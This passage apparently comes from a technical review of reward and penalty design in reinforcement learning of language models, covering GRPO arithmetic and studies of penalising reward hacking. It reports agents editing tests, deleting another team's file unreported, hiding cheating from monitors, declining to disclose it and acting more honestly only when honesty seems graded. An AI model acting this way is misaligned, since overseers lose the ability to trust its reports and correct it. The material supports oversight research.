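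This unevenness can affect which behaviour the agent settles on. In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), simulated agents with different constant baselines learned to reach goals of different values. Agents with low baselines, for which nearly every outcome counted as a reward, settled on a fixed behaviour sooner and tended to get stuck on a worse one. The proof also assumes that the algorithm learns from answers produced by the current version of the model. When it reuses answers from an earlier version, as many training runs do to save time, the baseline can change what the model learns, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains.

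### How GRPO weights each answer

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), published in 2024, compares each answer with the others in a group of answers to the same task. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a share *p* of the answers are right. The average score is *p*, so a right answer is 1 − *p* above average and a wrong one is *p* below. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

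*p* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*) × *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The standard deviation is the square root of this. Dividing by it gives the advantages that Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, derive:

right answer: (1 − *p*) ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*)) = √((1 − *p*)/*p*)

wrong answer: −*p* ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*)) = −√(*p*/(1 − *p*))

| Share of answers that are right | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Total on each side, per 100 answers |
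|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +9.95 | −0.10 | 10 |
| 10% | +3 | −0.33 | 30 |
| 50% | +1 | −1 | 50 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −3 | 30 |
| 99% | +0.10 | −9.95 | 10 |

An answer with the rarer outcome gets an advantage of larger size, positive or negative, but the totals for right and wrong answers are always equal in size. If one answer in ten is right, it gets an advantage of +3 and the nine wrong answers get −0.33 each, for a total of −3. Both totals shrink as either outcome becomes rare. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the sum of the absolute advantages in a group of *G* answers as 2*G*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of right answers. The sum is largest when half the answers are right.

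GRPO's weighting partly resembles Chen and colleagues' fixed-budget rule, in which each incentive also grows as its targets become rarer. But their institution spends the same amount at 5% compliance as at 50%, while GRPO's total push is less than half as large at 5% success as at 50%. GRPO also never has to switch from rewards to penalties, because it always applies both.

With two possible scores, GRPO gives the same advantages whether those scores are 1 and 0, 0 and −1, or 10 and −10, so doubling the penalty for violations has no effect.

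The choice between rewards and penalties matters again once there are three outcomes. Suppose that in a group of 16 episodes the coding agent repairs the program twice, tries honestly and fails ten times, and edits the tests four times. The advantages are:

| Scoring | Honest repair | Honest failure | Edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 for repairs | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Penalty of 1 for edits | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
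| Both | +1.88 | +0.21 | −1.46 |

The team needs both the reward and the penalty to rank the three outcomes correctly. Training with only the reward discourages honest failure and editing equally, while training with only the penalty encourages honest failure as much as success.

### When the rare behaviour is missing from the group

GRPO can respond only to answers that the model actually produces. If an agent violates the rules once in 1,000 samples, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one violation is

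1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

In the other 98.4% of groups, every episode gets the same compliance score. Each score equals the group average, so all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing about the violation from these scores. At a violation rate of 1%, about 15% of groups contain a violation, and at 5%, about 56% do. By the same arithmetic, an agent that complies once in 1,000 samples gets a usable reward in only 1.6% of groups.

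Large training runs partly make up for this. A run that samples 16 answers to each of 512 tasks produces 8,192 answers per update, of which about eight would be violations. A run with 16 tasks per update would produce about one violation every four updates.

When a violation appears, it is usually the only one in its group. It then gets an advantage of −√15, or −3.87, and the 15 compliant episodes get +0.26 each. This penalty is the same whether the true violation rate is 5% or 0.1%, because the algorithm uses the share of violations in the group, 1 in 16 either way. If all 1,000 samples formed a single group, the one violation would get an advantage of −31.6. Small groups therefore limit how far GRPO can make up for rarity by increasing the penalty.

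### Training on successes or failures alone

If rewards and penalties are equivalent on average, a model should learn about equally well from either. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on maths problems for 300 steps, with eight answers per problem, using only the right answers, only the wrong ones, or both.

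The results depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which had already seen a lot of mathematical reasoning, improved when it learned from only right answers or only wrong ones, but improved more with both. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got worse with either kind alone. When Qwen3-8B-Base learned only from right answers, its solutions got shorter until it was guessing the final answer without any working. When it learned only from wrong answers, its wording drifted further from usual and it sometimes produced garbled text.

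Training on right answers made the models' outputs less varied, while training on wrong answers kept them varied and made them longer. On the DeepSeek model, training on wrong answers gave worse results on the training problems than training on right answers, but better results on new problems.

These differences are surprising because Tang and colleagues' two objectives are mathematically equivalent. One raises the total probability of right answers, the other lowers the total probability of wrong ones, and these probabilities add up to 1. With unlimited fresh samples, both objectives would push the model in the same direction. But Tang and colleagues used only eight answers per problem and made several updates from each batch, so the equivalence held only approximately. That probably explains much of the difference, although their experiment did not isolate the cause.

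An agent with only two options must choose one if it avoids the other, but a language model has many ways to be wrong, so lowering the probability of one wrong answer may only make another more likely.

Tang and colleagues also varied the weights given to right and wrong answers when training Qwen2.5-7B-Math. The ratio between the weights mattered much more than their absolute size, and the model did best on new problems when right answers had half the usual weight relative to wrong ones. Giving right answers more weight sped up progress on the training problems but made the outputs less varied.

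In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) are more wary of giving failures extra weight. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems. Extra weight on failures produced fast early gains that later faded. The changes to the model became concentrated in a single direction, which left it less able to learn anything else. They recommend favouring successes only while the model solves few problems, and saving extra weight on failures for late in training.

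That order matches the policy of rewarding first and penalising later, but Decugis and colleagues use it to keep the model learning and its answers varied, not because of a budget. Their method starts with equal weights and shifts weight towards failures once the variety of the model's outputs has dropped to a set level. At both model sizes, it reached its best single-attempt accuracy earlier than the best fixed weighting did.

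### Giving more weight to tasks with a low success rate

GRPO gives the most weight to tasks that the model gets right about half the time. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) tests giving more weight to tasks that the model usually gets wrong. In one version, a right answer has an advantage of (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the model's success rate on the task, and a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. At a success rate of 10%, the advantages are +9 and −1, three times GRPO's. At 90%, they are +0.11 and −1, a third of GRPO's.

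The change helped models that started with almost no successes:

| Model and task | Accuracy at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, arithmetic puzzles | 2.5% | About 80%, compared with 74% for GRPO |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths (GSM8K) | 1.3% | Slightly better than GRPO |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, competition maths (MATH) | 38% | 53–56% with every weighting |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, maths (DAPO) | 30–40% | No notable difference |

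On the arithmetic puzzles, all the methods did about equally well until they reached 74%. The standard methods then levelled off, while the new ones kept improving on puzzles the model still rarely solved.

Heckel and colleagues' theory suggests why the starting point matters. GRPO's weighting is best for reaching a target success rate in the fewest updates, given a fixed total weight to distribute. But when successes are rare, most of the work goes into sampling answers until one is right. Once that work is counted, the best weighting strongly favours tasks with low success rates.

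Heckel and colleagues' weighting also penalises every answer in a group when all of them are wrong, which GRPO doesn't do. On the arithmetic puzzles, removing those penalties worsened the results. On GSM8K, however, groups with no right answers were so common at first that they dominated the updates, and the researchers had to switch off the penalties for the first 50 or 100 steps.

A group can also contain successes but miss a rare kind of success. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and 1% of all its answers use a rare but correct method. A group of two answers contains both right and wrong answers but misses the rare method 49% of the time. The figure is 92% for a group of eight, 72% for 32, and 8% for 256. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the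 rare method. Medium-sized groups often reinforce only the common methods, which can make the rare one rarer.

Plyusov and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths. They measured how often the model's first answer was right and how often at least one of 256 answers was.

| Training | One attempt | At least one right in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
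| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

Training with GRPO on groups of eight attempts per task more than tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but the model then solved fewer problems than before when given 256 attempts at each. F-GRPO multiplies each advantage by (1 − *p*) raised to a small power, usually 0.5, where *p* is the model's success rate on the task. This weakens the updates from tasks the model already does well. F-GRPO recovered most of the loss with no extra sampling. Across three models and three training algorithms, it raised the share of maths problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 3.9 percentage points.

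Heckel and colleagues' weighting and F-GRPO both weaken the training signal against rare violations. If compliance counts as success, a group with one violation in 16 has a success rate of 94%. GRPO gives that violation an advantage of −3.87, compared with −1 under Heckel and colleagues' weighting and −0.97 under F-GRPO with a power of 0.5. An overseer trying to remove rare violations would need the reverse weighting, with more emphasis on groups that nearly always comply.

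### When only the failures are reliable

All the methods so far assume that the checker's verdicts are correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies checkers that are right about failures but often wrong about passes. For example, failing one valid test shows that a program has a fault, but a program can pass two tests and still fail ten others.

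The checker's rejections were more reliable than its acceptances on answers that two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, gave before training. Answers it rejected were wrong 96–100% of the time, but answers it accepted were also wrong 20–78% of the time, depending on the task. Training that treats every accepted answer as a success therefore rewards some wrong answers.

Their method, NOPO, never rewards a pass. It lowers the probability of rejected answers, and eases off once an answer is clearly less likely than it was in the original model. It also multiplies the penalty by the share of the group that passed, so a group in which everything failed has no effect. With 16 attempts per problem, and averaged over five sets of coding, logic and maths problems, the results were:

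| | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9% | 48.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9% | 48.3% | 52.1% |

The final tests used the same problems as training, but with full answer checks that were unavailable in training. Xu and colleagues also tested models on three sets of coding problems other than the one they had trained on. Qwen3-4B solved 23.7% of these new problems before training on CodeContests, 29.5% after training with NOPO, and 23.3% after training with GRPO.

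NOPO's advantage over GRPO depends on the model having several attempts at each problem. On CodeContests, Qwen3-4B solved 37% of problems on the first attempt after GRPO and 27% after NOPO, barely more than the 25% it solved before training. With 512 attempts, it solved 67% after NOPO and 49% after GRPO.

NOPO also needs a checker that catches enough failures. On code problems, the checkers caught more than 80% of wrong answers, and NOPO beat GRPO by 3 to 7 percentage points. On maths problems, the models checked their own work and caught only 9–13% of their wrong answers. NOPO was 0.9 points ahead of GRPO on one model and 0.5 points behind on the other.

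When every answer in a group failed, Heckel and colleagues got better results on arithmetic puzzles by penalising the group, while Xu and colleagues did better by ignoring it. A likely reason is that Heckel and colleagues' models also received large rewards for right answers, which gave them correct answers to learn from. NOPO offers no such rewards, so penalising a group with no passes would teach the model only what to avoid. Even when these groups were ignored, long training on failures could make the outputs increasingly random, so Xu and colleagues kept the last version of each model from before that happened.

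### From wrong answers to misbehaviour

This arithmetic also applies to misbehaviour, because a training algorithm works with scores. A 0 for editing the tests affects the advantages in the same way as a 0 for a wrong sum. Under GRPO, each rare violation therefore gets a large penalty, but the total push against violations is small, and most groups contribute nothing to it.

A monitor's scores may be less reliable than a test's, because a monitor can flag an honest repair, whereas a valid test cannot fail a correct program. When violations are rare, most flags may be wrong and nearly all unflagged episodes are acceptable, which is the opposite of the situation NOPO was designed for. Penalising only flagged episodes would then train the agent mainly on the monitor's mistakes. NOPO suits an overseer better when violations are common, or when people confirm each flag. Penalising flagged cheating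 may also teach the model to evade the monitor.

Findings about the variety of right and wrong answers may not apply to misbehaviour either. Decugis and colleagues found that right answers to programming problems resembled each other and wrong ones differed widely. The reverse could easily be true of misbehaviour, since an agent can edit the tests in much the same way every time, while each honest repair depends on the fault. Penalties might then be more precise than they are for wrong answers. None of the five studies of right and wrong answers tested this, and Tang, Heckel and Decugis and their colleagues all list agent training as something they had yet to study.

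Maths training and oversight also have different standards of success. In maths, one right answer in 256 attempts can be valuable, so researchers try to preserve rare behaviour. An agent that breaks the rules in 0.1% of episodes has a 23% chance of doing so at least once in 256 episodes, and its overseer wants that behaviour to disappear. A training method that preserves rare correct answers might also preserve rare violations.

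*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) studies how to train misbehaviour out of models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour often suppressed the misbehaviour only superficially, so later training easily brought it back. GRPO suppressed it more strongly but sometimes made smaller models less capable.

To make up for the shortage of rare cases, the paper also proposes starting some training episodes partway through a recorded episode in which the model has already begun to misbehave, so that it has to recover from there. *MiRL* (2026) uses the same idea for agents that work in a command line. The agents misbehaved at mostly moderate rates from these starting points, so groups were more likely to contain both good and bad continuations. After training, three of the four measured kinds of misbehaviour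 were less common. The fourth, printing a binary file as text, was already rare and stayed at about 5%.

Both methods need recorded misbehaviour, and an overseer may have none if the behaviour is too rare to appear in testing. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of finding such cases by making a model more likely to produce them. Methods that changed only the model's instructions or internal activations stopped improving even with more computing power, and their samples remained quite unlike the cases the model would produce by itself. Methods that retrained the model on each example they found could do better, but they needed too much computing power to be practical.

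## Penalising cheating in the training of language models

Cheating, which AI developers also call reward hacking, means scoring well on a task in a way its setters did not intend. For example, a coding agent might edit its tests to get a passing score. Researchers have recently trained models in settings where cheating is rewarded and compared ways of stopping it, so there is now direct evidence on how well penalties work.

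### How often current models cheat

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

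OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Depending on the model, an overseer could face a base rate near zero or well above half.

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) gives agents difficult tasks in ten categories and plants opportunities to cheat. In one task, an agent has to use the contents of a photograph to work out where it was taken, but a file elsewhere on the computer contains the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices a clue to the file.

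Three models appear in both sets of results. Gray Swan's figures for two of them come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 77.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less than the other two models on both tests, and all three cheated more on CheatBench. Neither test estimates how often a model cheats in everyday use, because the researchers chose the tasks and, in CheatBench, supplied the temptation to cheat.

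An overall rate can also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one Gray Swan ranked first, scored 47% on CheatBench. It never cheated on the software engineering tasks, but cheated in 90% of the mathematical research episodes and in all of the tedious calculations. The rate also depends on the software that connects a model to its tools. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 42% of the time with its developer's own software and 97% with a general-purpose alternative. Agents in groups may also pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that many agents copied a teammate's cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it.

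### Warnings and clearer instructions

Instructions that threaten failure for cheating let an agent foresee the penalty. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested such a threat by giving 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

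Models respond to penalties they have only read about, but not all in the same way. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when warned. The kind of cheating also changed, so an overseer who monitored only the most common kind would have overestimated the improvement.

A different sort of instruction worked better in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026). Agents had to write short programs that matched a written specification and passed five tests, but one test contradicted the specification, so no honest program could pass all five. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

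Telling agents that a human auditor would review every file change had no reliable effect. But when Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, no agent cheated in any of 280 episodes. These included episodes with two further models that had cheated 69% and 100% of the time without the sentence. The agents' instructions were contradictory, and only the added sentence made clear which to follow. An overseer whose agents often cheat should probably check for contradictory instructions before penalising anything.

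Most tasks don't contain such an obvious contradiction, though. Phan and colleagues avoided impossible tasks and found that telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating without eliminating it. But Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work.

### Penalising cheats or leaving them out of training

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent cheating, shows how quickly training can raise the base rate. It used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. A flaw in the checker let the model replace the function that tested its programs with one it had written itself.

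Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of attempts, or about once every four updates at 256 attempts per update. But the problems were hard, so a cheat could easily be the only attempt in its group of 16 that passed. GRPO would then give it an advantage of about +3.87. In every run, the model learned to exploit the flaw within about 100 updates. After 200 updates, it cheated on 79% of new problems.

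The benchmark compares two ways of using a monitor to prevent this. One subtracts a penalty from the score of each flagged attempt, equal to the reward for a correct program. The other, called screening, leaves flagged attempts out of the update, so the model learns nothing from them. Each combination of method and monitor had three training runs:

| Monitor | Penalties | Screening |
|---|---|---|
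| Always right | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe on the model's internal activations | 0% cheating | One run learned to cheat |
| Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as judge | No run ended above 20% cheating | Two runs learned to cheat |

With every monitor, penalties worked better than screening. Screening let some cheating through even when the monitor made no mistakes, because the model sometimes replaced the test function and also solved the problem correctly. The monitor didn't count this as cheating, so the model kept earning rewards for these attempts. Replacing the test function became more common, which led to a little outright cheating.

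Screening can also make a poor monitor's mistakes more harmful. If the monitor misses 10 cheats among 256 attempts and removes nothing, those cheats make up 4% of the attempts in the update. If it also screens out 128 honest attempts, the 10 cheats make up 8% of the remainder and may have most of the high scores. In one run, the monitor eventually screened out more than half of the attempts, and the cheats it missed then dominated the training.

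A model that learns by trial and error receives few penalties for cheating if it rarely cheats. Those few were enough here because the overseer applied them from the beginning, before cheating had earned many rewards. In the runs that used the probe for penalties, the model cheated successfully at most 3 times and tried to at most 10 times, out of roughly 51,000 attempts per run. At the starting rate of 0.09%, it would have cheated or tried to about 46 times. The benchmark doesn't test whether penalties can remove the habit once a model cheats 79% of the time.

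### How large the penalty has to be

With a monitor that makes mistakes, a penalty equal to the reward may be too small. Suppose that a program earns 1 point for passing, whether honestly or by cheating, and that a flag costs *p* points. If the monitor catches a share *c* of cheats and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest attempts, the average scores are

cheating: 1 − *cp*

honest failure: −*fp*

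On a problem that the model can't solve, its alternative to cheating is an honest failure. Cheating scores worse than that only if

*p* > 1 ÷ (*c* − *f*)

With a perfect monitor, the penalty therefore has to be above 1. If the monitor catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, the penalty has to be above 1.25. If those rates are 70% and 30%, it has to be above 2.5.

*Steering RL Training* includes runs in which some of the perfect monitor's verdicts were reversed, so that it was right 90% or 70% of the time. The penalty stayed at 1. With the 90% monitor, one of the three runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%. By the formula, a cheat in these runs scored 0.1 on average and an honest failure −0.1, so on hard problems cheating still scored better than failing honestly. The other two runs may have avoided learning to cheat by chance, since a model that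 rarely tries to cheat may never do so when the monitor would miss it.

The probe did better than this, with no cheating, although it was right only 80% of the time during training. The judge also gave some protection despite being right only about half the time. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because it counts missed cheats and false alarms together. The judge caught 85–95% of cheats, and most of its errors were flags on honest programs. It was also better at recognising cheating and attempted cheating together than successful cheating alone, so it may have discouraged cheating earlier. With three runs for each monitor, chance could also explain some of these differences.

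In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested penalties of several sizes on a model that already cheated fairly often. Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve each programming problem. In the version where it could edit the tests, its instructions were to make them pass by any means necessary. Before reinforcement learning, it tried to cheat in about 16% of its attempts at a set of test problems. After ordinary GRPO training, cheating accounted for 82–91% of the attempts that passed.

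Jiang and colleagues then subtracted a penalty equal to a chosen strength multiplied by a monitor's score, which ranged from 0 for honest work to 1 for clear cheating. One monitor, HackTrace, used the model's internal activations while it was writing the program. The other used a self-report probe. It asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, supplied the answer "Yes", and examined the activations at that point. In one training set-up, the results on new problems were:

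| Penalty strength | Share of passes that were cheats: HackTrace | The same: self-report | Attempts that passed honestly: HackTrace | The same: self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 53% | 10% | 17% |
| 1 | 30% | 39% | 23% | 21% |
| 10 | 3% | 4% | 27% | 29% |

In another set-up, a strength of 2 was enough to cut cheating from 85% of passes to 2% with HackTrace and to 16% with the self-report probe.

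GRPO's weighting helps explain why the strength matters so much. Take the earlier group of 16 episodes, with two honest repairs, ten honest failures and four edited tests, but suppose that the edited tests pass the checker and that the monitor catches all four. The advantages are:

| Penalty | Honest repair | Honest failure | Edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| 0.5 | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
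| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.88 | +0.21 | −1.46 |
| 10 | +0.78 | +0.53 | −1.73 |

With a penalty of 0.5, the agent still learns to edit tests even though the monitor catches every edit. At 1, training discourages editing tests no more than it discourages trying and failing. Above 1, editing tests becomes the worst option. A very large penalty leaves little difference between an honest repair and an honest failure, but this problem disappears once the agent stops cheating, since a group with no edited tests has no penalties.

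Longer training sometimes makes up for a borderline penalty. At a penalty strength of 1, the models trained with HackTrace had stopped cheating altogether by updates 260–360, but with the self-report probe, cheats still made up 51% of passes.

Penalties should also cover failed cheats. An agent that deletes one failing test may still fail another, and a monitor trained only on cheats that worked may treat the deletion as acceptable. In the version with editable tests, 16% of attempts at the test problems involved cheating, but only 2% both passed the visible tests by cheating and failed hidden ones. Monitors that Jiang and colleagues trained only on successful cheats often rated attempted cheats as less suspicious than honest work on the same problem. An overseer who counts only successful cheats will underestimate the base rate of cheating and give the agent no reason to stop trying.

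### What penalties cost honest work

A wrong flag lowers the score of an honest program, and the training algorithm has no information about which part of the program caused the penalty. Training may therefore discourage good programming along with whatever triggered the flag. When cheating is rare, most flags can easily be wrong, so this harm may be greater than one would expect from the number of violations.

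In *Steering RL Training*, penalties and screening with a perfect monitor both produced models that solved more problems than a model trained without the flaw. Models became worse at programming as monitors became less accurate, with a correlation between monitor accuracy and performance of 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. The judge clearly harmed performance under either method. At the same monitor accuracy, screening harmed performance slightly less than penalties did, by about 2.3%, probably because wrongly screening out an attempt only wastes data, while wrongly penalising one teaches the model something false.

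When the monitor was unreliable, penalties prevented more cheating but screening preserved slightly more programming skill, so an overseer has to choose which matters more. Both methods could match the performance of the model trained without the flaw even with an imperfect monitor.

Large penalties that depend on a monitor's suspicion score can magnify small errors in that score. At a penalty strength of 10, an honest program that passes with a score of 0.12 receives 1 − 10 × 0.12 = −0.2 points. An honest program that fails with a score of 0.02 also receives −0.2 points, so a difference of 0.1 in the scores cancels the reward for solving the problem.

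Jiang and colleagues' results show little sign of this during the first 120 updates. Compared with ordinary GRPO, penalties more than tripled the share of attempts that passed honestly and raised the share that also passed the hidden tests from 3–6% to 16–17%. The penalties removed the reward for cheating, which seems to have mattered much more than any wrong flags. But HackTrace was an unusually accurate monitor. In the longer runs at a strength of 10, the honest pass rate with its best version was about 20%, down from about 30% in the earlier results. Either the penalty or the longer training could have caused this drop.

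### When the monitor stops working

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early warning that penalties can teach a model to evade its monitor. They penalised a reasoning model for visible signs that it intended to cheat and, as Futurism reported, the model became better at hiding its cheating instead of stopping.

Some monitors stay accurate during training much better than others. Jiang and colleagues also tried a simple monitor that looked only at which words appeared in the model's programs. At first, it gave cheats higher scores than honest programs about 96% of the time. By update 240 this had fallen to 14%, far worse than guessing, and 46% of passing attempts in training were cheats. HackTrace, which was not used in that training, could still detect 96% of these cheats. A monitor that examined the programs' structure as well as their text remained accurate throughout,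 and cheats stayed at about 1% of passing attempts.

In *Steering RL Training*, the monitors became about 16 percentage points less accurate over the runs in which the model learned to cheat, while their accuracy changed little in the other runs. There were too few runs to show that the model was evading the monitors. A fall in flags during training could mean that the model has stopped cheating or that the monitor no longer detects it. An overseer can check which has happened by keeping a second monitor out of the training and comparing the two monitors' results.

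### Rewarding a model for admitting that it cheated

Models don't usually disclose unprompted that they have cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not disclose it when asked. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the reasoning of the three models that cheated identified the contradiction between the tests and the specification in 95% of episodes, but the models clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

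An overseer can reward honesty about cheating separately from success on the task. In its late-2025 work on "confessions", OpenAI asks a model to follow its answer with a report on whether it obeyed its instructions, and scores the report only for honesty. Admitting a violation doesn't lower the score for the answer. This reward encourages honesty but doesn't directly discourage cheating, so it mainly helps the overseer find violations.

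Siegel and Turpin describe a related method called verbalization fine-tuning. In their example, the question includes a hint that a professor believes the answer is A, and the model has learned that following the hint earns a reward even when A is wrong. An ordinary model follows the hint and invents a justification. Models that had first practised acknowledging such hints still took the shortcut, but they almost always mentioned the hint when they did, so a monitor could see what they were doing.

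The base rate of cheating also affects these methods. If a model cheats in 79% of episodes but always reports that it didn't, its reports are wrong 79% of the time, and training will quickly discourage the denials. If it cheats in only 0.1% of episodes, the same denials are right 99.9% of the time, so the model gets very little practice at admitting to cheating unless the overseer adds episodes that contain violations.

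Rewards for honesty can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. Phan and colleagues mention a training run that Anthropic undid after its agents had learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. If admissions earn points and unnecessary ones aren't penalised, a model can score well by confessing to everything. The overseer therefore has to check what happened in at least some episodes, as it would to apply a penalty.

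### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions and keeps the rewards the same. As Anthropic explains it, the overseer explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, then removes the request when people use the model. If a model is rewarded for cheating against its instructions, it may learn that breaking rules is rewarded. The request is meant to make it learn to follow an unusual instruction instead.

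The method addresses a problem that penalties don't solve. A cheat that the monitor misses still earns its full reward, however large the penalty is. If the instructions forbid cheating, training rewards the model for disobeying them each time the monitor misses a cheat.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tested inoculation by fine-tuning models on examples of bad behaviour. The models picked up less of the behaviour but still learned most of the useful skills in the examples. Anthropic also tried inoculation in reinforcement learning, where models that learn to cheat can go on to lie about their goals or sabotage other work. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that this wider misbehaviour was most common in models warned against cheating and least common in models encouraged to cheat. Anthropic uses inoculation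 when training Claude, as a backstop for cheating that its monitors miss.

Inoculation prompting was less successful at preventing cheating itself. In *Steering RL Training*, some models trained with inoculation prompts rarely cheated once the prompts were removed, while others almost always cheated. The prompt that explicitly described the flaw in the checker gave the most protection, but it also reduced programming performance the most.

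These results are compatible because Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiment measured whether cheating spread into other kinds of misbehaviour, while the benchmark measured whether the model kept cheating. A training team could use penalties to reduce cheating and inoculation to limit the harm from cheating that the monitor misses, although the benchmark tested them only separately. The two methods conflict somewhat, since the model would lose points for doing what its instructions allowed.

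### Whether a lower rate means less cheating

A model might stop cheating because training has made it more honest, or because it has learned that graders reward honesty. In either case, it would do equally well on a test where honesty was obviously being graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell the two cases apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

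Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, take two copies of a model and train them on fictional documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards a certain coding style and a developer that prefers a different one. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If *f* is the first style, then

grader gap = how often the model uses *f* when the grader prefers it − how often it uses *f* when the developer prefers it

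If the copies use the style 70% and 25% of the time, the gap is 45 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the developer would have a negative gap. The grader's preference must conflict with someone else's. Otherwise, a model might use the grader's preferred style only because it assumed the user wanted it too.

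They applied this measure to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. Gaps between other pairs, such as the user and the developer, stayed small. As a check, they measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, and found a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

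Other tests measured the model's honesty. In one, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator. The version from early in training was about as honest when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty as when they said that it rewarded finishing the task. The version from late in training was much more honest when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty.

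Suppose a model cheats in 1% of episodes when honesty appears to be graded and in 20% when only results appear to count. An obvious test of honesty will measure the 1% rate. Penalties applied under the same conditions might then halve the rate the overseer sees, to 0.5%, while leaving the 20% rate unchanged.

It's unclear how far this applies to the low rates in Gray Swan's results. The o3 experiment used an older model, before any safety training, and most of the measurements concerned coding style. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so developers can't train on them directly, but a model might still recognise the kind of test. CheatBench provides some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that models cheat less when they suspect a test, because agents that said they suspected an honesty test cheated no less than the others. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it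 shouldn't look at a colleague's work and then opened the file in its next action.

An overseer can check more directly by measuring how often the model cheats when it thinks honesty is being graded and when it doesn't, before and after adding a penalty. If the rate falls only when the model thinks honesty is being graded, the penalty has mostly taught it about the grader. Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for this during training, when the team can still change the incentives.

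## Audits, fines and credit for stopping when an agent can hide a violation

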